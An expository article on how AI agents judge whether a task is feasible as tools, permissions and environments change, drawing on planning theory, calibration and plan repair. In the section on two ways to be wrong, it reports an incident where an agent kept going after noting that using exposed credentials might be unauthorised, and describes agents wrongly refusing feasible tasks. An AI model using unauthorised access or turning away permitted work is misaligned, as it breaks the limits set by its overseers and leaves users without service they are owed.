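# Checking whether an action is feasible before taking it: AI agents whose tools, permissions and environments change

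## What a feasibility check is and what can change under it

A feasibility check is a judgement about whether an AI agent can complete a task in its present situation. The agent or the software around it makes this judgement before the agent acts. Agents now send email, run code and move money, so an agent that starts a task it cannot finish may waste a lot of computing time or leave a transaction half done. Tools, permissions and surroundings can change between the check and the action, sometimes within seconds, so a judgement that was correct when it was made can be wrong by the time the agent acts. Such a judgement has gone *stale*, and the interval between the check and the action is the *check-to-use gap*.

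### The model, the loop and the scaffolding

A large language model on its own takes in text and produces text. To act, it needs tools, which are functions such as "search flights" that a program runs when the model writes the function's name and arguments in the right format. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines an agent as a model plus the code around it, which builds the prompt, processes the answer, calls the tools and keeps track of state. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, describe the basic arrangement as a loop. The model receives a prompt and picks an action, the code carries it out, and the result is added to the next prompt, until something ends the loop.

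*Scaffolding* can refer to all the tools, prompts, memory and control code that determine what the model sees and can do. Some engineers use "scaffold" for what a developer assembles before a run and "harness" for the whole surrounding layer, but Gertler and colleagues point out that running systems keep reassembling the scaffold, so the two do not stay separate.

Scaffolding determines much of what a model can do. Gertler and colleagues report that the same model (Claude Opus 4.5) scored 2% on the benchmark SWE-Bench Mobile with one coding scaffold and 12% with another. Scaffolding can also change while the model stays the same, whether between releases, between runs, or within a run when an agent edits its own tools or configuration. The model's weights contain no record of the change, so unless the new prompt includes it, the agent has to find out by trying.

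### One task, five tools

Suppose a travel company runs a customer service agent, and a customer wants a refund for an order and a new seat on Friday's evening flight. The agent has tools to look up orders, issue refunds, search flights, book seats, and message the customer. Company policy lets it make payments without asking anyone. On Monday morning the request is feasible because the means to fulfill it exist, the agent is allowed to use them, and it can use them well enough.

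Suppose an engineer now retires the refund tool. If no other route remains, this breaks the first part, the means. But if the booking tool can also reverse a charge, the refund is still possible and the agent should carry on. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) ran into this in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* when they removed tools to make tasks impossible. In one case they removed a dictionary, but a wiki and a search engine could still do its job. An agent that finds a tool missing should therefore look for a substitute before it stops.

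Suppose instead that the refund tool stays but a manager withdraws the agent's permission to pay. The agent still has the means, but it lacks permission, the second part of feasibility. It cannot check for permission by trying the call, because the software may not enforce the rule. Gertler and colleagues distinguish the sandbox, which sets the technical boundary around an agent's actions, from the permission model, which governs what the agent may do inside that boundary. They note that each can fail while the other holds. For example, a process inside a sound sandbox can still delete files it had no authority to delete. Permission also has more than two settings. In their example, a research agent may search the web freely but needs the user's approval to upload a file. If the manager now requires approval for refunds, the agent should ask for it.

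In the third case tools and permissions are untouched, but the last seat on the Friday flight sells. This breaks the means again, only now the missing thing is out in the world, where no tool list or permission file would reveal it. The agent learns of it by searching, and a search result of "one seat left" is good only until somebody else buys the seat. (Planning theorists would write "a seat is free" as a *precondition* of booking, a fact that must hold for the action to work.)

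None of these changes affects the third part, ability. The company could reduce ability by swapping in a weaker model, or by changing the date format the booking tool expects without documenting it. Even adding tools could reduce it. In *EVOHARNESSBENCH*, Ke, Patil and colleagues (2026) enlarged agents' tool catalogues in stages while keeping every tool that the earlier tasks required, and performance on those earlier tasks fell by 12.1%. The agents had become worse at finding and using the tools they needed in a larger catalogue, and listing the available tools would not have revealed this decline.

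Not all researchers count an agent's ability as part of feasibility. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (Chen, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) deliberately excludes it, defining a task as feasible if its requirements and the available environment support completion. An agent may still fail at a feasible task. Under this definition, a task's feasibility doesn't depend on which agent attempts it, which makes scoring easier. But someone deciding whether to hand over the refund needs a definition that includes ability, because the customer's refund depends on whether the chosen agent can complete the task.

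An action that all three parts together allow is called an *affordance*. The psychologist James Gibson coined the noun in *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book on visual perception, for what an environment offers an animal, for good or ill. He meant it to refer to both the environment and the animal, so a surface at an adult's knee height affords sitting to the adult but may not to a child. For an AI agent, an affordance is an action it can currently take, given its tools, permissions, surroundings and abilities. Booking the Friday flight may no longer be an affordance by noon on Monday, even if it was one that morning.

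### When the evidence arrives

The simplest feasibility check is an instruction in the prompt. Cheng and colleagues tell the model to assess, before it executes anything, whether the available tools suffice, and to answer STOP and name the missing item if they do not. This works for a retired refund tool, because the model can see the tool list from the start, but it cannot work for the sold-out flight, because the tool list does not show whether seats are available.

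*AgentAbstain* (2026) is a benchmark of 263 pairs of tasks, in each of which the agent should act on one version and hold back on the other. In 166 pairs, the agent can detect the reason for holding back before execution. In the other 97, it can discover the reason only by using the tools. These proportions are a design choice and do not estimate what agents meet in deployment, but the 97 pairs show why one check at the start is not enough. Chen and colleagues place the judgement at the first moment when decisive evidence is available, which may come after a tool call. Until then, it can be correct to begin the task.

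"Before acting" is therefore best read as before each action that changes something. Looking up the order and searching for flights change nothing, so the agent can do both first and learn most of what it needs. Suppose the customer wants the refund only if the new seat is available. An agent that issues the refund before searching has made a serious mistake, even if every call succeeds, because the search may show that the seat is unavailable.

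### Two ways to be wrong

The *false continue rate* is the share of infeasible tasks that an agent carries on with, and the *false stop rate* is the share of feasible tasks that it declares impossible.

An agent that carries on with an infeasible task at least wastes money. In an illustration from Cheng and colleagues, similar to the refund case, a payment tool is missing, and an agent that notices immediately spends less than a tenth of what it would spend if it kept trying until it failed. Carrying on can also do harm, because an agent with no legitimate way to finish the task may use an illegitimate one. Chen and colleagues cite OpenAI's investigation of a 2026 incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, in which an agent acknowledged that using some exposed credentials might be unauthorised, but the activity continued. OpenAI listed persistence on apparently impossible tasks among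 the contributing patterns.

People notice wrong stops less. The customer gets a polite message that a refund is not possible, which looks just like a correct refusal unless someone checks.

Neither rate means much alone, because an agent can avoid all false continuations by always stopping, or all false stops by never stopping. Chen and colleagues saw something like this when they ran an automated search for better scaffolding and rewarded it only for justified stopping. On retail tasks that the search had not used, correct stops stayed at 8 of 32, while the number of feasible tasks the agent completed fell from 19 of 32 to 9. After a second search that also rewarded completed work, the agent completed 19 of 32. The agents ran each task only once, so a difference of one or two tasks could be noise, but a drop of ten is less likely to be.

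Scores that combine the two errors guard against this, but the choice of score matters. An agent that always stops scores 50% on a plain average over equal numbers of possible and impossible tasks. It scores zero on *paired accuracy*, the main measure in *AgentAbstain*, because a pair counts only when the agent handles both versions correctly. Cheng and colleagues also use a combined score, which gives an agent credit for stopping on an infeasible task or completing a feasible one. An agent that correctly labels a task feasible but then fails to complete it gets no credit.

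An operator who knows an agent's false continue and false stop rates also needs to know how often impossible tasks occur. Suppose 20 of 1,000 requests are impossible. An agent with a false continue rate of 50% will attempt 10 of them, and if its false stop rate is 5%, it will also turn away 49 customers it should have served. Which error does more harm depends on what the failed attempts can break.

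### Putting a number on it

Before attempting a task, an agent can state its probability of success, called its *in-advance confidence*, rather than give only a yes or no. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) distinguish this from the more commonly studied confidence that a model reports after answering. They argue that the earlier estimate matters most where failure has serious consequences, because it can help in deciding whether to begin.

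An agent's *capability self-model* is whatever it uses to predict what it can do. The term doesn't imply an inner diagram or consciousness. The stated figure is one piece of evidence about the self-model, and the agent's choices about which tasks to accept and where to stop are another. The two can disagree, since an agent may well identify a blocker and continue anyway. The self-model might draw on habits from training, the tool list in the prompt, or notes saved from earlier runs, and these go out of date in different ways. Ke and colleagues warn that memories and procedures learned with an earlier, narrower set of tools can misdirect an agent once the set has grown.

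Three terms describe how well an agent predicts its own success. An agent is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match its results, so that it succeeds on about 70% of the tasks to which it assigns a 70% chance. *Overconfidence* is its mean predicted success rate minus its actual success rate. *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the predictions rank successes above failures. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success got a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.

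| Task | Stated chance of success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refund a single item | 90% | Success |
| Rebook a direct flight | 80% | Failure |
| Refund a split payment | 70% | Success |
| Rebook a family of five | 60% | Failure |

The mean prediction is 75% and the agent succeeds half the time, so it is overconfident by 25 percentage points. AUROC compares the prediction for each success with the prediction for each failure, which makes four pairs. The success predicted at 90% ranks above both failures. The success predicted at 70% ranks above the failure at 60% but below the one at 80%. The success ranks higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

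Subtracting 25 points from every prediction reduces overconfidence to zero but doesn't change the order of the tasks or the AUROC. The agent's behaviour can still change a lot. If it attempts any task with a prediction above 50%, it attempts all four with the original numbers, including the two it will fail. With the lowered numbers (65, 55, 45 and 35), it attempts the first two and declines the others, which avoids one failure but gives up one success. Reducing both failed attempts and missed successes would require a better ranking of the tasks.

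Zero overconfidence doesn't show that a model is well calibrated either, because overconfidence is measured as an average, and errors in opposite directions cancel. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were most overconfident on difficult tests and substantially underconfident on easy ones, so a badly calibrated model could appear well calibrated on a mixture of the two.

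A stated probability of success is also useful only if it is close to the particular agent's actual success rate. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked two models to predict their success on the same command-line task, and both answered 88%. GLM-5.2 then solved it in 26 of 32 attempts (81%), while the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B never solved it.

The same thing can happen to a single agent over time. Suppose the travel agent estimates an 80% chance of success on refunds and succeeds on 80% of them. Then the engineer retires the refund tool, no substitute exists, and the success rate drops to zero. If the agent still estimates 80%, it is now overconfident by 80 percentage points, even though the model hasn't changed. Outdated information can also make an agent too cautious. An agent with a saved note that refunds are impossible may keep refusing them after the tool comes back,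 which raises the false stop rate.

### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether real agents behave like this. Planning theory supplies proofs that a goal is unreachable, which hold as long as someone has described the actions and facts correctly. Benchmarks that remove a necessary tool test whether agents notice a gap the experimenter already knows about. Asking agents to forecast their own success measures the self-model more directly, but researchers have to change the tools or the scaffolding to find out whether the forecast changes with them.

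Training studies give evidence on whether agents can learn to recognise their limits, and whether that ability carries over to unfamiliar tasks. Trials of failure predictors and of checks outside the model indicate how much of the checking other software can do. Work with robots and people adds cases where the body changes, so an earlier judgement of ability becomes wrong even though every tool is still available. Only observation of live tools and deployed agents can show how often any of these changes occur, which determines how much a laboratory error rate matters in use.

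## Preconditions, reachability and proofs of impossibility in planning theory

In planning theory, a goal is feasible if, according to a written description of the current facts and available actions, some sequence of those actions leads to it. Much of the field still writes these descriptions in a form that comes from a robot project at the Stanford Research Institute. *STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) presented a program that searches for such a sequence. The program's name, short for Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, now also refers to the way it describes actions.

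### States, actions and the update rule

In the simplified version that most later work uses, a state is a set of facts, and any fact outside the set is false. An action *a* consists of three sets of facts: its preconditions pre(*a*), an add list add(*a*) of facts it makes true, and a delete list del(*a*) of facts it makes false. Together the two lists are its effects. The agent can apply *a* in state *s* if every precondition is in the state:

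pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*

The new state is the old one with the deleted facts removed and the added facts put in:

*s*′ = (*s* − del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*)

The order in which an action deletes and adds facts can matter. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, describe an action for going through a door. It deletes every fact of the form "the robot is in room *x*" and then adds the robot's new room. If the deletion came last, it would remove the new room too, leaving the model with no location for the robot.

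The travel company's refund and rebooking look like this, assuming one seat is left on the Friday flight:

| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | look-up tool | order known | (nothing) |
| Book seat | booking tool, seat free | seat booked | seat free |
| Refund order | refund tool, permission to pay, order known, payment held | refunded | payment held |

On Monday morning six facts are true: each of the three tools is available, the agent has permission to pay, a seat is free, and the company holds the customer's payment. The goal is the set {seat booked, refunded}. Permission is an ordinary precondition here, so a planner using this table will not schedule a refund without it, even if the payment software would accept the call.

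The table doesn't state that booking a seat leaves the refund tool in place. Earlier systems built on pure logic needed a separate axiom for each thing an action left unchanged, such as an axiom that objects stay where they are when the robot moves. This is the *frame problem*. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970), the technical note that preceded the published paper, avoids it by assuming that an action changes only what its lists mention. This convention saves a lot of work, but it doesn't cover changes made by anyone other than the agent. If another customer buys the last seat, no action in the table has deleted "seat free", so the planner's state is out of date.

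### Checking a plan from the goal backwards

Suppose the agent plans to look up the order, book the seat and then issue the refund. If it checks each action's preconditions only when that action comes up, it might book the last seat before finding that the refund tool is gone.

Working backwards from the goal avoids this. If the facts in a set *G* must hold after action *a*, then the facts that must hold before it are

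(*G* − add(*a*)) ∪ pre(*a*)

provided that *a* doesn't destroy anything in *G*. In words, cross off what the action will supply and write in what it needs. Planning theorists call this step *regression*. Repeating it from the last action to the first gives:

| Steps still to run | Facts that must hold first |
|---|---|
| Look up, book, refund | look-up tool, booking tool, refund tool, permission to pay, seat free, payment held |
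| Book, refund | booking tool, refund tool, permission to pay, seat free, payment held, order known |
| Refund | refund tool, permission to pay, payment held, order known, seat booked |
| None | seat booked, refunded |

All six facts in the top row hold on Monday morning, so the plan will work if nothing else interferes. The refund tool appears in every row until the refund is done, so the agent should confirm it before booking anything. The rows also show which changes can spoil the plan at each stage. Once the agent has booked the seat, "seat free" drops off the list and the number of seats left no longer matters. Permission to pay still matters, and if the agent checked it before booking, the result may be out of date.

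Fikes and colleagues built this into the robot. They stored each plan in a *triangle table*, which has a column for each action and one extra column on the left. An action's column holds the facts it added, and lower rows keep only those that later actions have not deleted. The left-hand column holds the facts from the starting situation that some action needs. For any step, a rectangle in the lower left of the table, which they called a *kernel*, contains all the facts that the rest of the plan requires from that point. The four rows above are the kernels of the refund plan.

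A program called PLANEX ran the plans. It checked the kernels backwards from the goal until it found one whose facts were all true, carried out the next action from that point, and then searched again. This let the robot skip steps that had become unnecessary and repeat steps that had failed. In the refund case, if a colleague has already booked the seat and the order details are available, the refund kernel is true and the agent goes straight to the refund. The stored plans also had variables in place of particular rooms and boxes, so if a robot found a door locked, PLANEX might rerun part of the plan through a different room.

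When no kernel was true, PLANEX called for a new plan. An agent following this rule will replan if an engineer retires the refund tool after the booking. It will also replan if it loses the order details at that point, because the two earlier kernels need a free seat and the agent has just taken the last one. In the second case, looking up the order again would be enough. Fikes and colleagues observe that a short sequence of actions leading back onto the old plan is typically sufficient, though choosing between such a repair and a completely new plan is a separate problem.

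PLANEX's designers considered replanning after every step but rejected it because it would take too much computation. Checking kernels, the conditions that must hold for the rest of the plan to work, takes less computation, but PLANEX checked them against its stored model of the world. If that model is out of date, a kernel can pass when it should fail.

### Ruling out every plan at once

To show that a task is impossible, an agent must rule out every possible plan, including long ones that nobody has thought of, so one failed plan isn't enough. The agent can often do this quickly with *delete relaxation*, which treats actions as if they never made anything false, so no fact is ever lost. *SAP Speaks PDDL* (2014), which applies planning to business processes, describes the same idea by saying that variables "accumulate, rather than change, their values".

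Suppose the engineer retires the refund tool before the agent starts. The test runs as follows.

1. Begin with the facts that are true now: look-up tool, booking tool, permission to pay, seat free, payment held.
2. Find every action whose preconditions are in the set, and put in what it adds. Looking up the order adds "order known" and booking adds "seat booked". Keep "seat free", although booking would really delete it.
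3. Repeat with the larger set. The refund action now has everything except the refund tool, and no action adds that. Nothing new appears, so stop.
4. Look for the goal. "Refunded" is missing, so no plan exists.

If the relaxed task has no plan, the real task has none either, as *The Metric-FF Planning System* (2011) states. This is a proof because every precondition requires some fact to be true, so the extra facts in the relaxed task can never block an action, and any plan that works in the real task also works in the relaxed one. The test is also fast. *The FF Planning System* (Hoffmann and Nebel, 2011) shows that the number of rounds cannot exceed the number of actions, since the process ends when a round makes no new action available.

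The test finds substitute actions automatically if the description includes them. Suppose the booking tool can also reverse a charge, and the description lists this as an action with the preconditions "booking tool", "permission to pay", "order known" and "payment held". The first round adds "order known", the second adds "refunded", and the test no longer reports the task as impossible.

A task that passes the relaxed test may still be impossible. Suppose the refund tool is available again, but the customer's card has expired, so the only way to pay for the new seat is with the money the company holds from the old order. Booking and refunding now both require "payment held" and delete it, so whichever the agent does first leaves no money for the other. The task still passes because the relaxed test ignores deletions. "Payment held" remains true after the seat is booked in the first round,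 so the same money can be refunded in the second.

If the description is correct, delete relaxation never rejects a possible task, but it lets through some impossible ones, typically those where steps compete for a resource that can run out. It is therefore a good first filter for an agent, which can rule out any task that fails the test but should look further at those that pass.

### How hard the exact answer is

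An exact test would have to keep track of deletions, which makes the problem far harder. Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, with no limit on time. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and computer scientists generally assume that no fast method solves all cases of them.

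The problem is in PSPACE because a planner can search using little memory. With *n* facts there are 2ⁿ possible states, and no plan needs more than 2ⁿ steps, because any loop back to an earlier state can be cut out. To decide whether one state can lead to another within *N* steps, Bylander's procedure tries every state as a halfway point and applies the same test to each half. Repeated halving reaches single steps after about *n* levels, and the procedure stores only a few states at each level, though it may try an enormous number of halfway points.

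To show that no problem in PSPACE is harder than deciding whether a plan exists, Bylander translated the workings of any computer with limited memory into a planning task, with each machine step as an action. A fast test for whether a plan exists would therefore quickly solve every problem in PSPACE. The result holds even when each action has at most two preconditions and two effects. If actions have only positive preconditions and delete nothing, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, which is why the relaxed test is fast. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) report in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1* that it is still unknown whether planning with one precondition and one effect per action is NP-complete. Researchers believe that NP-complete problems are easier than PSPACE-complete ones.

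A feasibility check that finishes quickly on every possible task must sometimes be wrong or give no answer. This limit concerns the worst case, and practical tasks can be much easier. Hoffmann and Nebel found that in almost all the benchmark domains of their time, a planner could in principle find a plan in polynomial time, though not necessarily the shortest one. They had developed their planner on examples from many of those domains, so its speed there is weaker evidence of how fast it would be on unfamiliar tasks.

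The refund table contains nine facts, which makes 512 possible states, and any computer can search them all in an instant. Thirty facts would make more than a billion. The computation will rarely be a serious obstacle for an agent with a handful of tools, but it might be for one that has to coordinate hundreds of bookings, permissions and payments.

### Certificates of unsolvability

A plan is easy to check by applying the update rule to each action in turn and seeing whether the goal holds at the end. Traditionally, a planner that reported "no plan exists" gave the user no evidence to check, even though a software bug can make such a report wrong. To discourage guessing, the 2016 planning competition for proving unsolvability had a rule to disqualify a planner from a whole domain if it wrongly called a task unsolvable.

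Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2017), in *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning*, devised a form of evidence that a separate program can verify. The planner supplies a set of states *S* with three properties:

- the current state is in *S*;
- no goal state is in *S*;
- every action applied to a state in *S* leads to another state in *S*.

Every plan starts inside the set and can never leave it, so no plan can reach a goal. In a shorter account, *Inductive Certificates of Unsolvability for Domain-Independent Planning*, the same researchers illustrate this with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse. A player can slide a box along an outer wall but can never move it away from the wall. If the box's target is not along that wall, the states with the box on that wall form such a set.

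For the retired refund tool, let *S* contain every state in which "refund tool" and "refunded" are both false. The current state is in *S*, no goal state is, and no action in the original table can make either fact true from a state in *S*. Eriksson and colleagues show that whenever the relaxed test fails a task, such a set can be built by requiring all the facts that never appeared in the test to be false.

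Certificates can also prove impossibility where the relaxed test passes. In the expired-card case, let *S* contain every state in which at most one of "payment held", "refunded" and "seat booked" is true. The starting state is in *S* because only "payment held" is true. Booking and refunding each require "payment held" and replace it with one of the other two facts, and looking up the order changes none of the three, so no action leads out of *S*. The goal requires two of these facts to be true at once, so the agent can never reach it. A planner can find this proof automatically by working out which pairs of facts can never be true together, but it must then track pairs as well as single facts.

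The verifier tests the third property one action at a time. This is quick relative to the length of the certificate if the planner writes the set in one of several suitable logical forms. But *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) notes that for most kinds of planning, the certificate's length can grow exponentially with the size of the task.

To measure the overhead of this in practice, Eriksson and colleagues modified an existing planner and ran it on 702 unsolvable tasks. With a search heuristic based on delete relaxation, the ordinary planner found 212 of them unsolvable within 30 minutes each. The modified version produced certificates for 136, and the verifier confirmed 123 within four hours each. With a different heuristic, the figures were 223, 191 and 155. The shortfalls came from limits on time and memory, and every certificate that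 the verifier finished checking was valid. Even these unoptimised prototypes confirmed more than half of the impossibility results.

Many agents work under a spending limit, so they need to know whether a task is possible within a budget. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025) describes certificates that prove no plan costs less than a given amount. A program can verify these certificates in polynomial time.

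Under these definitions, removing a tool can break a plan, but adding one cannot. A certificate can fail when a tool is added, though the verifier needs to check only the new action. Removing a tool cannot break a certificate, because the agent then has fewer ways out of the set. For example, if the booking tool gains the ability to reverse charges, that action leads out of the set for the retired refund tool, and the certificate fails. The certificate also stops applying if the engineer restores the refund tool, because the current state is then outside the set. An agent that saves the note "refunds are impossible" should save the certificate with it, so that it knows which changes should make it check again whether refunds are possible.

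### The preconditions nobody listed

All these proofs are about the description, and the main objection to relying on them is that nobody can write a complete description. The computer scientist John McCarthy called this the *qualification problem* in *Circumscription*. Crossing a river in a rowing boat requires oars and rowlocks that are present, unbroken and fit each other. One can keep adding conditions until the rule is almost impossible to apply, and somebody will still think of another. The refund similarly requires that the payment provider is online, the customer's bank account is still open, the amount is under any daily limit, and so on.

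A missing precondition can make a plan fail even when every listed fact holds, but it can't overturn a proof of impossibility, because extra requirements only make a task harder. A missing action can overturn such a proof. McCarthy imagines giving someone the puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two. The person proposes walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge, and nothing in the puzzle rules out a bridge. Cheng and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they removed a dictionary and a wiki turned out to do the same job.

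McCarthy's own reply is to reason by default. The designer describes an action as working unless something prevents it, and lists the known obstacles instead of everything the action needs. The reasoner then assumes that the only obstacles present are those that follow from the facts it has. *Circumscription* is McCarthy's formal rule for making that assumption. For the refund, the known obstacles might be a missing tool, a withdrawn permission and an outage at the payment provider. If the agent sees no sign of any of them, it concludes that the refund will work. If an outage notice then arrives, it withdraws the conclusion. Ordinary logical deduction can't do this, because a conclusion that follows from some facts still follows when more facts are added.

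This makes the rule usable again, but it turns a proof into a conjecture. McCarthy is clear that the conclusion is correct only if the reasoner has taken all the relevant facts into account, which nothing guarantees outside the conventions of a puzzle.

McCarthy doubted that replacing the assumption with a probability would help. He argued that people settle on the normal reading of a situation before they think of odd possibilities such as sea monsters, let alone how probable they are. This argument is weaker against a success rate taken from experience. If 80% of past refunds went through, that figure already reflects failures from causes nobody listed. But it applies to future refunds only while those causes stay about as common as they were.

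The agent can also gather more information before it acts. McCarthy says that a cautious program might search for further facts before carrying out its plan. *Sensing actions*, such as searching for flights or reading the current permissions, change what the agent knows without changing the rest of the world. They suit facts that change often, like "seat free", where a default assumption would be reckless. However, they cover only the facts that somebody thought to check, and the answers can go out of date at any time. Some facts are also hard to sense in advance. For example, the agent may be able to learn that a bank will reject a refund only by sending it. Software that learns preconditions from past tool calls could add facts to check, but only from failures that left some trace in the record.

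PLANEX could partly handle unlisted causes of failure because it checked the state of the world after every action. If the box had not moved, the program could detect the failure without knowing the reason. An agent that does the same can catch many problems that no advance check would find, although it may catch them too late if the action is irreversible. But the STRIPS description gives the agent no way to decide when to stop retrying. Suppose the refund fails because the customer's bank account has closed, which nobody listed as a possibility. Every fact in the refund kernel is still true, so PLANEX's rule would select the refund again. To stop, the agent has to infer from the failures that something outside its description is wrong, and it needs some way to decide how many failures are enough.

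## When planning theory says to repair, replan or give up

When an agent's plan breaks partway through, the agent can change the broken part and keep the rest (*plan repair*), discard the plan and make a new one from the current state (*replanning*), or give up and perhaps hand the task to a person. Suppose the travel company's agent has booked a customer's flights and hotel, and the airline then cancels the return flight. Finding another return flight would be a repair. Replanning the whole trip might produce a cheaper one, but it could also move the customer to a different hotel after they have told friends where to meet them.

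### Whether repair saves computation

Nebel and Koehler (1995) proved in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation* that repairing a plan is no easier in the worst case than planning from scratch, even though most of the plan already exists. Suppose a planner starts with an empty plan and no goals, then adds one goal at a time and modifies the plan to fit. A task with ten goals takes ten modifications. If every modification were quick, planning from scratch would be quick too, which is very unlikely because Bylander proved that planning is PSPACE-complete. Some modifications must therefore be about as hard as planning itself, even though the old and new tasks differ by a single goal.

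*Conservative* modification, which keeps as much of the old plan as possible, can make the problem even harder. Nebel and Koehler describe a restricted class of tasks where planning from scratch takes polynomial time but conservative modification is NP-complete. Choosing which steps to keep is what adds the difficulty. In their proof, the old plan contains two steps for each variable in a logical formula, and the new plan has to drop exactly one of each pair. Each choice sets a variable to true or false, and the planner can complete the new plan only if those settings make the whole formula true. Researchers know of no fast method that always finds such settings.

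Nebel and Koehler also timed a planner on block-stacking tasks. Modifying the old plan never took longer than planning from scratch when the old and new tasks differed only in the number of blocks, but it sometimes took more than five times as long when the tasks had less in common.

### Plan stability

Besides saving computation, keeping a plan can help those who depend on it. Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006) argued in *Plan stability* that a new plan's resemblance to the old one is valuable in itself, since other people and agents may be relying on the old one. They changed the starting state or goals of planning tasks after a plan had been made but before it was carried out. For replanning, they gave the planner only the new task, while for repair they gave a version of the planner LPG the old plan as well. They then counted the actions that appeared in only one of the old and new plans.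 Repair kept more of the old plan and could also be faster.

*When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) quotes figures for one version of DriverLog, a benchmark about delivering packages by truck. Repair changed 8.9% of the actions in the first step of the original plan, while replanning changed 66.0%.

Goldman, Kuter and Freedman (2020), in *Stable Plan Repair for State-Space HTN Planning*, extended the comparison to disruptions in the middle of a plan. They used two planners, three domains and more than 700 problems. Repair kept more of the old plan with both planners, but it wasn't consistently faster. LPG repaired plans faster than it replanned in one domain, but in the other two it did both within a few hundredths of a second and neither was clearly faster. They designed the disruptions to keep every task solvable, so the experiment doesn't show how long either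 method would take to discover that no plan exists.

These findings are compatible with Nebel and Koehler's proofs, because the proofs concern the worst cases and the experiments measured ordinary cases from a few benchmarks. LPG also avoids the extra difficulty of conservative modification, since it searches near the old plan but doesn't guarantee the smallest possible change. Nebel and Koehler also recommend conservative modification when changing a plan has drawbacks of its own, which was Fox and colleagues' concern.

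The number of changed actions only roughly measures the disruption from changing a plan. If the customer has promised to meet friends at seven, switching to another airline with the same arrival time changes as many actions as moving to a later flight, but the later flight might break the promise. In *The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning*, Talamadupula, Smith and Kambhampati (2014) compared planners that started afresh, kept the plan similar, or kept commitments to others, and found that none of these aims was a good substitute for another. An agent that needs to keep its promises should therefore record them, because staying close to the old plan may not be enough.

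### A threshold for repairing, replanning or giving up

Tewari's paper, published in November 2026, combines the costs of computing and of changing a plan into one decision rule. (Tewari works at Omega Venture Partners, an investment firm focused on AI, and discloses that the paper's themes could affect investments the author may hold.) The rule compares three payoffs:

- repair: *V* − Δ(*d*) − *c*(*d*) − σ*k*(*d*)
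- replan: *V* − *C* − σ*K*
- give up: *W*

Here *V* is the value of the best plan still available, and *d* is the share of the remaining actions that the damage affects. Repair has a computation penalty of *c*(*d*), produces a plan worth Δ(*d*) less than the best one, and changes *k*(*d*) actions. Replanning has a computation penalty of *C* and changes *K* actions. The *stability penalty* σ is the harm to other people and agents from each changed action. Giving up has a value *W* because a person might finish the task.

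Tewari assumes that the cost of repair starts at zero and rises with the damage, while the cost of replanning stays the same. If replanning is worth more than giving up, the agent should then repair when the damage is below a certain threshold and replan when it is above it.

Suppose the travel agent is arranging a group trip with twelve actions left, worth $100 to the company. A new plan costs $10 to compute and changes nine actions. Repair costs $12*d* to compute, loses $18*d* in quality and changes 6*d* actions. The best choice then depends on how much each change costs other people:

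| Cost to others per changed action | Total cost of replanning | Total cost of repair | Repair is better if the damage reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $10 | $30*d* | fewer than 4 of the 12 actions |
| $2 | $28 | $42*d* | fewer than 8 |
| $7 | $73 | $72*d* | any number |

The agent should sometimes keep a repaired plan that is worse than a new one. If the damage reaches six actions, repair costs $15 and replanning costs $10, before counting the effect on other people. But repair changes three actions instead of nine, so it is the better choice if each change costs other people more than about 83 cents.

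The stability price matters more when planning is cheaper. If a new plan cost $1 instead of $10 and nobody minded changes, the agent should replan after damage to even one action. With a stability price of $2 per change, it should still repair damage that reaches up to five actions. Tewari concludes that as language models make planning nearly free, other people's reliance on a plan becomes the only reason to keep it. A developer who leaves out the stability price may get an agent that rewrites its plan after almost every disturbance.

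An agent should give up when neither repairing its plan nor replanning is worth more than giving up. At $2 per change, a new plan for the trip is worth $72 after costs, so the agent should not replan if handing the trip to a colleague is worth more than that. Giving up for this reason doesn't show that the task is impossible.

Tewari extends the model to plans that may fail, which helps with a problem PLANEX could not solve. That robot program would keep retrying a refund to a closed bank account. Suppose the damage is too deep to repair and handing the task over is worth $40. A new plan costs $10 to make. It is worth $82 if it works, after paying $18 for the changes, and if it fails the agent can still hand the task over and get the $40. Trying again is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 10/42, or about 24%. The agent should lower its estimate after each failure and stop once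 the estimate falls below 24%. An agent that overestimates its chances will keep trying for too long.

### How far the damage spreads

One broken action can affect many others. If the agent can't book a flight to Rome, it may also have to reconsider the Rome hotel and the museum tickets. Tewari counts the broken action and every later action that depends on it, directly or through other actions. If every action is equally likely to break, the average number that the agent must recheck is

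1 + *R*(*G*)/*n*

where *n* is the number of actions left and *R*(*G*) is the number of pairs in which one action depends on the other. The 1 is the broken action itself, and *R*(*G*)/*n* is the average number of actions that depend on it.

Suppose the twelve actions form a single chain, each depending on the one before. The first action has eleven others depending on it, the second has ten, and so on down to zero, which makes 66 dependent pairs. The average is 1 + 66/12 = 6.5 actions. If the agent can arrange the same work as three separate chains of four, each chain has 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 pairs, for a total of 18, and the average falls to 1 + 18/12 = 2.5 actions.

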